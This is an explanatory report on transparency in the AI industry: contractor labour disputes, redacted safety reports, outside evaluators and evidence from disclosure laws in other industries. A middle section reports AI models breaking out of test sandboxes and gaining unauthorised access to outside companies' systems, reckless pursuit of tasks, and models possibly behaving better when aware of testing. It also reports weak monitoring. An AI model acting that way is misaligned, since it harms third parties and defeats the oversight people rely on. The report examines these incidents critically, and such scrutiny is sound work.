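The dispute over Google's raters began in early 2025, when a rater named Levario circulated an Alphabet Workers Union survey about wages and conditions at the contractor GlobalLogic. GlobalLogic then introduced a policy on "social spaces", and the union filed a complaint accusing the company of illegally silencing workers, according to Fortune (2025). The union argued that Google's parent company, Alphabet, should ensure that its contractors respect workers' legal rights.

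In August 2025 more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products lost their jobs in at least two rounds of layoffs. They described their working conditions to Wired, and *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (AI News, 2025) reproduces the Wired report. Raters objected to time limits of about five minutes per task, and at least two filed complaints with the federal labour board alleging that they had lost their jobs for organising or speaking up.

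Planned automation, as well as retaliation, could explain the job losses. Wired saw internal documents that indicated plans to automate the rating using data the raters had produced. Goreja (2025) also reports that workers feared they had trained their own replacements. Google confirmed that the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors and said those companies were responsible for their working conditions. OpenAI had said much the same about Sama two years earlier.

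### What the developers disclose

The three developers in these disputes have said little about their labour contractors except in response to news reports.

| Developer | Labour contractors it has named | Standards for pay or protection | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | TaskUs and Accenture, on its sub-processor list | Says it has wellness standards, but gave no details in its reply on Kenya | Fairwork audited Sama, but only after OpenAI's work there had ended |
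| Google | GlobalLogic, in its reply on the layoffs | Says contractors are responsible for conditions | None known |
| Meta | Sama, when it ended the contract | Said Sama fell short of its standards, but not which ones | Fairwork audited Sama in 2023 and 2025 |

OpenAI's list covers only customers' data, so it would not need to include a contractor like Sama, which labelled text that OpenAI supplied. Contractors have sometimes disclosed more than their clients. Sama's client list, for example, has included Microsoft and Meta. These disputes became public because workers talked to reporters, not because a developer published anything, so the absence of Anthropic, Amazon and xAI from them is no evidence that their contractors treat people better.

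In the Stanford index, Wan and colleagues score developers on what they disclose about data workers' pay, protections and location, not on the working conditions themselves. Fairwork goes further in its newer certification scheme. It asks the company at the top of the supply chain to write labour standards into its supplier contracts, and sends auditors back one to two years later. Fairwork's 2025 report does not name any AI developer that has joined the scheme.

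### Whether naming a contractor helps workers

Clothing brands publish lists of their factories partly so that unions can take complaints to the brand. The argument for AI developers naming their contractors is that the developer controls the budget and can change the terms of the work, whereas a contractor that raises its prices may lose the business.

The evidence supports the first half of this argument. The Alphabet Workers Union could press Google because it knew whom GlobalLogic's raters worked for, and the Kenyan moderators could sue Meta for the same reason. Sama's liquidation makes being able to sue Meta far more important, because a moderator who had sued only Sama would be seeking money from a company that is closing. Ngugi reports that The Oversight Lab, a human-rights group, criticises the outsourcing system for leaving workers in that position. The group wants compensation,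 investigations of the companies involved and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

There is less evidence that this pressure works. Google referred the complaints back to GlobalLogic, OpenAI answered the petition in general terms, and Meta has spent years contesting its responsibility in court. Unlike the neighbours of a data centre, workers often already know who the client is, so they would learn little from a published name. It would be more useful to organisers trying to reach people at several contractors. Kanyugi's group, the Data Labelers Association, had 800 members in October 2025 and was preparing a code of conduct for the big labelling platforms. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes its campaign against low pay in AI training, moderation and sex-chatbot work. A list of developers and their contractors would show the association which clients to ask to adopt its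 code.

### Whether exposure costs workers their jobs

The opposite worry is that publicity drives the work away. Kenya has several examples besides Meta's exit. Sama laid off 260 moderators in early 2023 and turned to labelling images, according to Privacy International's *Kenyan content moderators sue over working conditions*. Another contractor, Cognizant, had already left content moderation, according to Platformer's *The content moderation problem that isn't going away*. In March 2024, as its Kenyan workers began to complain publicly, Remotasks shut down in the country and locked them all out of their accounts.

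In most of these cases the contractor withdrew, not the client. Meta's departure in 2026 is the clearest example of a client leaving after bad publicity, and that publicity was about privacy more than pay. Clients also leave for reasons unrelated to working conditions. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reports that OpenAI began phasing out its work with Scale AI in June 2025, after Scale's deal with Meta, an OpenAI competitor. Secrecy about conditions would not have protected the dozens of jobs that, according to Faisal's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (2026), Scale cut in December 2026 from the team that serves AI labs.

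Workers are therefore at risk, largely because of contracts that let a client leave at little cost. Sama paid no severance when it chose not to renew a fixed-term contract. A developer could reduce the risk by promising to give a contractor time to fix problems before ending the contract, and to fund several months' notice for the workers if it does end it.

When one contractor leaves, the harm does not end if another takes over the work. *Wellbeing in Crisis*, Heyworth's student report on Meta's moderators in Africa, cites an investigation whose headline was that Meta's newer moderators "Face Worst Conditions Yet".

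## Safety reports whose key evidence is withheld

Workers who label data can tell reporters what they read and what they earned. Outsiders have more trouble getting evidence about whether a model is dangerous, because most of that evidence is the developer's own test results and records of what its models did. The public sees what the developer writes up and what a few invited evaluators can publish.

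### What developers publish about danger

Developers usually release a model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities, limits and safety test results. Some also publish accounts of incidents in which a model caused harm or nearly did. The Stanford index gives points for risk disclosures but, as with energy figures, does not verify them.

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether it will keep developing and deploying them. The August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which models act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers that it had missed.

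In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with admissions that nobody had forced it to make, assuming it had not silently omitted anything worse. A company that wanted only to look good would have left those admissions out. But readers of the public version cannot test Mowshowitz's assumption, because Anthropic removed some passages before publishing it.

### What the law requires, and what companies may cut

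Two sets of rules now cover safety reports. One is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Because the threshold measures computation rather than ability, a developer that learns to train a strong model with fewer operations could avoid having to report on it.

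The European Union's AI Act also imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable models. Developers can show compliance by following its voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still binds both companies.

| | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
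|---|---|---|
| Published | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model with summaries of its risk assessments | Summaries of the framework and model reports, only where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Sent only to government | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days; summaries of risk from models in internal use | Full frameworks and model reports; serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days |
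| Permitted cuts | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires a company that redacts a document to describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and to keep the full version for five years. It does not require an outside audit. Only California's attorney general can seek a fine for a violation, and would first have to learn of it, perhaps from an employee, since the law protects certain whistleblowers. The fine is also small for companies the size of Anthropic, which pays SpaceX more than $1 million an hour for computing power.

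Europe's AI Office is better able to check, because it can demand documents and test models itself. The Commission's power to fine these developers was due to begin in August 2026. EU residents benefit only indirectly, however, because the AI Office receives the full model report, while the public may get a summary or nothing.

Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's SB 53, and describes its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Its long Risk Reports go well beyond the summaries the law requires. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility.

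### METR reads the internal version

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. The contents page divides the argument into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". Some concern how the models are disposed to behave, such as the claim that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others concern safeguards, which Anthropic expects would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

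METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, assessed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but they based it mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

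Anthropic and METR therefore agree on the risk rating for July's models but would disagree about later ones. If the risk is low because a model cannot do much harm, the case for a low rating weakens with each more capable model, but it could hold for several generations if the risk is low because training and monitoring work.

The reviewers read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public who read all 186 pages, however carefully, would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. Anthropic may have had a good reason to remove the examples, since a description of what monitoring misses could help someone evade it, but removing them also made the company look better.

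The terms of the review allowed Anthropic to veto publication or redact any part, including this finding, but it did neither. METR changed some wording and points of method in response to Anthropic's feedback, and left its conclusions unchanged. Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply to the criticism of its monitoring.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on the internal report, so they could see what Anthropic had cut from the public version but not what it had never written down.

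For its March review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had already received a version with five passages that were redacted from the public one. In May it found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version, which suggests that an outside reader can at least improve what a company publishes.

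### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic replaced the veto with better terms for METR on 15 October, five days before the misalignment review came out. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had begun giving six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

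According to OpenAI's account of its external testing, the company has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. It went further in November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access, for assessments of risk | A scope agreed with each assessor |
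| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor publishes independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Delay | METR published its November assessment a week after its work on site ended | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Payment | None to METR for the November assessment, but free use of models | Not clear |

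The advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that a blind spot or a friendship with the company is less likely to affect all four organisations than a single one. Anthropic's arrangement gives its single evaluator a broader view. When the scope is narrow, a problem can stay hidden even if nothing is redacted, because nobody may have permission to look where it is.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the access METR had for its November assessment of Anthropic. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Their time was equal to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks.

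In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (September 2026) argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks independence and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. He quoted METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. He thought METR would probably have to decline the job under the standards that bind accountants.

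The objection about independence is weaker now than when Gyges made it. METR has since said publicly that Anthropic's monitoring is worse than it looked and that Anthropic's risk report was inadequate, which a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to do. METR also does not depend on Anthropic's money, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But Gyges's point about authority still holds. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access and OpenAI could end its assessors' access. No law currently prevents either company from doing so.

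Google and Meta have allowed more limited access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, and gave it non-public information about how they use and monitor AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then approved which non-public facts could appear in the public one. Neither Google nor Meta appears to have accepted embedded evaluators since. xAI did not take part and does not appear to have offered comparable access to anyone.

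### What Anthropic's incident disclosures can show

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

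SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report this. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and a separate clause on models that deceive their developer excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. Anthropic notified the affected organisations and encouraged other developers to search their own records.

In *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Constellation Research asked whether the disclosure was marketing, since a model that can break into a company is evidently capable. But admitting that its models had attacked strangers could also hurt Anthropic's reputation, which makes marketing a less likely motive. OpenAI's disclosure may have been a stronger one, because after a rival had just admitted a problem, Anthropic could expect questions about its own tests.

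The first account was incomplete. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did, but missed a set from runs in which the model also had internet access. It found the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The missed set contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

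In July, Anthropic said nothing about the January incident because it did not know about it. Readers could not have known that, and they cannot tell what silence means at a developer that has announced no search. This uncertainty is central to Dye's model. The number of incidents a company admits is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are, because it depends partly on how hard the company looked.

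Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and said it appeared that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. A letter to Congress presented the incidents as a result of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". In September Anthropic concluded that the models had been misaligned in two ways, by disregarding evidence that the systems were real and by pursuing their task recklessly. It wrote that it should not have based such strong claims on what Claude said it believed, and that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe.

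According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also walked back the letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting its account in public. But for about six weeks, anyone who relied on its interpretation, including members of Congress, had a more reassuring explanation than the evidence supported. Anthropic has published the full transcript of the most serious incident, so outsiders can now examine that one themselves.

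The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges this. The institute and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the competing explanations are better training and the models' awareness that they were being tested. If the second is right, the improvement may not carry over to real use. A reader with only the company's account might never have learned that the explanation was disputed.

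Anthropic also hardened its test environments, added tests for the behaviour it had missed and set new requirements for the outside firms that run its models without the usual safeguards. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. The incidents themselves gave the companies reason to do this, so publicity may not have been the cause. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, and to let employees share confidential information with METR.

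### Telling a justified redaction from a convenient one

Anthropic says it withholds some safety evidence from the public because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold specifics, but a company can be honest about how well a monitor works without publishing instructions for getting past it. In its October review, METR reported, without repeating the examples, that the monitoring was weaker than it appeared, and Anthropic allowed that statement to remain. Anthropic could have included a similar statement in its own August report.

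Commercial secrecy is harder to judge because a company may withhold the same information either to avoid speeding up a dangerous race or to win it. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers.

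The withheld evidence mattered because the conclusion was uncertain. METR's central estimate from one benchmark index was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR also says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the conclusion to a general audience, which had to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

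Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, accepts that outside scientists must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should be able to see the evidence and reach their own view. Otherwise nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She adds that competitors learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, because private exchanges are legally and socially difficult. Withholding evidence to slow a rival's research can therefore also slow the rival's safety work.

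A difference between the public and private versions of the August report is harder to defend. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

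Anthropic had some grounds for its public wording, since it thought the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But publishing the missing caveat would have let the public know that Anthropic was less sure than it sounded about a question that affects how much caution is due, without teaching competitors anything about how to speed up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

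A visible redaction is still better than a summary that omits evidence without saying so, because it proves that the company holds the evidence, so readers can at least ask about it. METR's terms improve on this by letting it disclose whether Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. In November, METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

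For each important redaction, an evaluator could state whether the hidden material raised or lowered its concern. This would be the most useful addition to a redacted report, and it would seldom reveal a trade secret. Developers could agree to it in their contracts without waiting for a new law. In California, the attorney general could also compare a redacted document with the original, which SB 53 requires the company to keep, but only for five years.

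## What compulsory disclosure did in mining, water, energy and supply chains

Laws such as California's SB 53 are based on the assumption that companies manage a risk better when they have to disclose it. No causal study appears to have tested that assumption on an AI developer. The nearest is *How to Disclose?* (2026), which covers the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, where a policy on disclosing the use of AI was introduced in August 2023. The study estimates how disclosure affected the money that projects raised, but does not measure harm.

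SB 53 would be hard to study well. The law has been in force for less than a year and covers only a few developers, so researchers have almost no similar companies to compare them with. The EU's data-centre scheme covers many more sites but keeps each site's figures confidential.

Older disclosure laws applied to thousands of mines, wells or water systems and left out others much like them. Most studies of these laws use difference-in-differences, which compares how the two groups changed. Suppose injuries at mines under a new rule fall from 10 a year to 8, while injuries at exempt mines fall from 10 to 9. Better equipment may explain the fall of 1 that both groups share, so researchers attribute only the extra fall of 1, or 10%, to the rule. The method fails if injuries in the two groups would have changed by different amounts without the rule.

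### Mine safety records in investor reports

In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. In response, Congress included a section in that year's financial reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act, requiring companies registered with the US securities regulator to report their mines' serious safety violations to investors. The federal mine-safety agency had been publishing violations and injuries at each mine on its website since 2000. But its database often listed a subsidiary or joint venture as the owner, so readers could not easily tell which large company was responsible.

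Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared about 2,700 mines under the rule with about 23,500 whose owners were exempt (*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, working paper 2016, journal article 2017). Safety citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the exempt mines. But coal miners produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

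Investors reacted to the reports even though the facts were already online. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% when companies reported that inspectors had found an imminent danger at one of their mines. Mutual funds also cut their holdings, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment.

Inspectors may have become more lenient once they knew that a serious citation would reach investors. However, Christensen and colleagues found no rise in minor citations, which would be expected if inspectors had been downgrading serious violations. Public anger after the disaster may also have put more pressure on large listed companies than on private ones. This is less likely because the two groups of mines had responded alike to a 2006 safety law that also followed fatal accidents, though those accidents killed half as many people.

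This result applies to AI companies better than most of the others. Crusoe's air permit application at Abilene was public too, under a name that few people would connect with OpenAI. A similar rule for data centres could make listed companies report permit violations at every site. If, like the mining rule, it had no exception for facts too small to matter to investors, SpaceX could not leave out a turbine because it was a trivial part of its business. But the mining rule applies to mine owners, so a data-centre version would need to cover rented sites to reach a tenant like Anthropic. It would also miss any company not registered with the regulator.

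### Water reports from utilities that customers cannot leave

In 1996 Congress required American water utilities to report contaminants and violations to their customers every year. Utilities serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report. Bennear and Olmstead's *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008) examined 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and found that those required to mail reports cut their total violations by 30% to 44%. The result may not hold elsewhere, mainly because it comes from a single state with few systems in each size group.

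Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the test with national data from 1990 to 2001. Systems serving up to 500 people had to provide a report only on request, while larger ones had to publish it, for example in a local newspaper. The economists matched similar systems on either side of each size limit and found that disclosure reduced health-related violations by about a third for at least four years. Mailing the report or posting it online may have helped a little more, but the evidence was weaker.

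It is unclear why the reports worked. Customers could not switch to another utility, and they drink so little of the water they buy that switching to bottled water would barely affect a utility's revenue. If customers' complaints had driven the effect, it might have varied with their income, race or politics, but it did not. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that utilities learned about their own problems and changed their procedures. But the smallest systems had to write reports too, so writing one cannot explain the whole difference. Managers may have taken the results more seriously because they knew a newspaper would print them.

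The violation counts are also imperfect. A government audit estimated that states reported only 76% of health-related violations to the national database, and earlier research found that some utilities timed or placed their samples to avoid a violation. Baker and colleagues could check for one kind of gaming, in which a utility adds disinfectant to kill more microbes but creates by-products that may cause cancer. They found no sign that utilities had avoided microbial violations by committing by-product violations instead.

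An annual report may improve a water utility without protecting its customers in the meantime. Mountain Citizen's *When water safety violations arise, quick public notification can help* describes research by the economist Michelle Marcus, who found that households bought bottled water only when they heard about a problem immediately. The yearly totals that Amazon has promised would reach a town long after the hot week when its data centre used the most water.

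Unlike water utilities, AI companies also have no legal limit to exceed. A utility that reports too much of a contaminant has violated a legal standard and clearly needs to fix the problem. Readers have no comparable national standard for judging whether the 355 million gallons Google used in The Dalles in 2021 was too much. Publishing the figure starts an argument about how much water the town can spare, and the company may win that argument.

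### Fracking and the salt in nearby rivers

Of these cases, fracking is the most like an AI data centre. Energy companies inject fluid underground to release oil and gas, and the process produces large amounts of salty, toxic wastewater. Federal regulation is minimal, and where several operators work in the same area, neighbours often cannot tell whose waste has reached a river. From about 2010, many states made operators disclose their names, the location of each new well and the chemicals in the fluid.

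Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, used measurements of river water instead of relying on operators' figures. Their data covered more than 150,000 wells in 16 states between 2006 and 2019. They compared levels of four salts that are concentrated in fracking waste in areas with fracking and nearby areas without it. After the disclosure rules took effect, salt concentrations in the fracking areas fell by 9% to 14% relative to the other areas. An earlier version of the study, *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (2023), had put the upper figure at 17%.

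The details support the claim that fracking companies had changed their practices. The jump in salt levels three to six months after drilling began, when a well produces most of its wastewater, shrank by 22%. Spills became less common. Salt levels did not fall significantly in areas with only conventional drilling, which the rules did not cover. Companies drilled slightly fewer wells, but most of the improvement came from handling the waste better.

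The study also gives the strongest evidence that disclosure can improve conduct through public pressure. After the rules took effect, local newspapers reported more on fracking's environmental effects, campaign groups gained volunteers and protests became more common. River water quality improved more in counties that had a newspaper or an environmental group.

States chose when to adopt the disclosure rules, and some may have done so because opposition to fracking was already growing. That opposition could have led to cleaner rivers even without disclosure. Bonetti and colleagues tested for this and concluded that the timing was plausibly unrelated to such pressures. They also found that other fracking regulations did not explain the result. The role of protest is less certain than the fall in salt, because places with more protest probably differ from those with less in ways that no dataset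 records.

For AI companies, the result suggests that site-level disclosure could lead to changes that don't stop the project, such as pollution controls on a gas turbine. Disclosure looks less promising in a county with no local paper or organised opposition, where a developer might prefer to build. Southaven is a harder case, because residents already knew who the operator was, and the number of turbines still grew despite national press coverage and a lawsuit. A fracking company could satisfy its critics by storing wastewater properly, but xAI's critics want it to stop running machines that its data centre depends on.

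### Publishing emissions plant by plant

Since 2010 the United States has required large industrial plants to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The usual threshold is 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. The 6,200 or so plants that reported in the first year produced roughly half of the country's emissions. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared them with Canadian plants, which had been publishing their emissions since 2004. After the American figures became public, the American plants' emissions fell by 7.9% relative to those of the Canadian plants.

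Plants began measuring their emissions in 2010, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not publish the data until January 2012, so Tomar could separate the effects of measurement and publication. Emissions did not fall significantly while plants reported only to the regulator, which is a reason for caution about the EU's data-centre scheme. This finding is less certain than the main result because Tomar had to estimate what the plants emitted before they began measuring.

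Managers seem to have used the data to compare their plants with others in the same industry. Plants that emitted more than their peers for the same output later made larger cuts, and the gaps within industries narrowed by 20% to 31%. The cuts were also larger in states whose senators favoured climate action, which suggests managers were worried about future laws. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the public.

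Each plant certifies its own figures, which makes the reports less reliable. The EPA runs electronic checks and can fine a company for false reports, but by the time of Tomar's study it had never taken enforcement action under the programme. Some of the 7.9% fall could therefore come from changes in how plants reported their emissions, although companies also increased their capital spending, which is consistent with replacing equipment.

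In 2013, Britain made listed companies publish their total emissions in their annual reports. Figures for many individual sites were already available through the EU's carbon market, so the law mainly saved readers from having to trace each site to its owner. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) found that British companies cut emissions at their sites by about 8% relative to listed companies elsewhere in Europe. The British companies' profit margins did not change significantly.

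More than two-thirds of the British companies had already given some emissions data to a voluntary scheme. Downar and colleagues suggest that the law completed the move to full disclosure that voluntary reporting had begun. Companies with many sites, foreign operations or several lines of business cut their emissions less, perhaps because readers still found their totals hard to interpret. The study relied on carbon-market data, which are externally verified but cover only European sites, so it could not rule out that companies had moved some emissions elsewhere. Separate research found no evidence that they had.

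The emissions total a company reports under the British law would be a poor measure of the emissions of an AI developer that rents its computers. The law covers emissions from a company's own equipment and from the energy it buys, but most companies' emissions come from their suppliers and customers. According to *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains*, the charity CDP put these on average at 11.4 times the emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy combined.

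### Pollution that moved out of sight

The American programme looks much less successful once exempt plants are included. Yang, Muller and Liang studied power plants, for which data exist both above and below the 25,000-tonne threshold. Plants that had to report cut their emission rates by 7%, close to Tomar's result. But emission rates rose by 25% to 56% at small exempt plants owned by the same companies, according to NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), a summary of an early version of the study. In the journal version, Yang and colleagues conclude that there was no reduction across whole companies.

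Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues also found disappointing results for companies under the programme. Their emissions per unit of business activity fell, but their absolute emissions did not fall more than those of other companies. Tomar's 7.9% figure is good evidence about the plants that reported, but the study by Yang and colleagues is more informative about power companies' total emissions because it includes the plants that did not have to report.

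A threshold of 25,000 tonnes would be too low for an AI campus to slip under with its own gas plant. At 1,050 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the rate behind the estimate of Anthropic's emissions, the threshold corresponds to

25,000 × 2,205 ÷ 1,050 = 52,500 megawatt-hours a year,

or an average output of 6 megawatts. Crusoe's plant at Abilene is 60 times that size. A bigger gap would open if a law covered only data centres that a company owns, because developers can send many computing jobs to another site without moving any equipment.

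The United States may also soon stop collecting this evidence. In September 2025 the EPA proposed permanently ending reporting for 46 categories of emission source, according to its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). The agency was still working on the proposal in February 2026, when it postponed that year's reporting deadline from March to October.

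Companies can also improve the things they report at the expense of everything else. China required some listed companies to report their anti-poverty work in addition to general social and environmental reporting. Jiang, Kang and colleagues (2023) found that these companies spent more on fighting poverty but also polluted more. A law that required AI companies to report only the energy used per chatbot prompt would carry the same risk.

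### Conflict minerals and the buyers who left

The worst outcome came from another section of the Dodd-Frank Act. Armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo were earning money from mines, so Congress required listed companies to investigate and report whether their tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold came from there or from neighbouring countries. Companies could still legally buy Congolese minerals, but tracing a shipment to a particular mine was difficult. Many buyers stopped purchasing from the region because buying elsewhere was an easy way to report a clean supply chain.

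Small-scale miners and their families lost income. *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea, 2016) compared villages near the affected mines with other villages, before and after the law. On its most conservative estimate, infant deaths near the mines rose from 60 to 146 per 1,000 births. It also found some evidence that mothers had cut back on health care for their babies.

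Congress had hoped violence would fall, but it did not. Gold is easier to smuggle than tin or tungsten, so armed groups had reason to turn to gold mines. In *More Legislation, More Violence?* (2018), Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt used data up to 2015 to compare districts with different numbers of mines. In a district with an average number of gold mines, the law increased battles by 44%, looting by 51% and riots by 28%.

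The size of these effects is uncertain. The Congolese government imposed its own ban on mining in the eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the American law. Records of deaths and battles in a war zone are also incomplete. But both studies point to harm, and neither supports the idea that the law quickly made mining communities safer.

AI companies could cause similar harm if a disclosure law made it embarrassing to hire annotators in Kenya without helping the annotators, who could lose their jobs as Sama's staff did when Meta left. Data centres are harder to move once built, but before construction starts, a developer can choose a county where fewer people will ask questions.

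### Nike's factory list and what followed

The clothing industry has more experience with supplier lists than any other. In the late 1990s, campaigners began pressing brands to name the factories that made their clothes. Nike released the addresses of the factories making Duke University's clothing in 1999, and in 2005 Nike and Levi Strauss published lists of their suppliers worldwide. Hannah Jones, who ran corporate responsibility at Nike, hoped that brands would tackle bad conditions together instead of treating them as a competitive problem (Jones (2005), in *More Collaboration, Please*).

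Doorey, a Canadian scholar of employment law, interviewed senior executives at both companies. The companies had invested heavily in better factory inspections before publishing their factory lists, because they expected outsiders to check the sites. Neither reported any harm to its business, and both said the lists had helped brands that used the same factories work together. The interviews are useful evidence of how companies prepare for disclosure, but the executives were describing their own decisions and there was no comparison group.

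Doorey's *The Transparent Supply Chain* (2011) urges other companies to follow the first ones to publish. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, he also thinks those first companies should support compulsory disclosure, so that brands that do not check their suppliers cannot hide behind those that do. OpenAI took a similar position in November 2026 when it asked lawmakers to limit developers' use of NDAs.

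Fashion brands have been slow to publish lists of their suppliers. Fair Labor Association's *Supply Chain Transparency* cites an estimate that 47% of the biggest brands now publish the names of their manufacturers. Human Rights Watch (2019) criticised brands that refused to publish because the industry's voluntary initiatives did not require it, even though they funded and helped run those initiatives. AI developers could make the same excuse about their own industry bodies.

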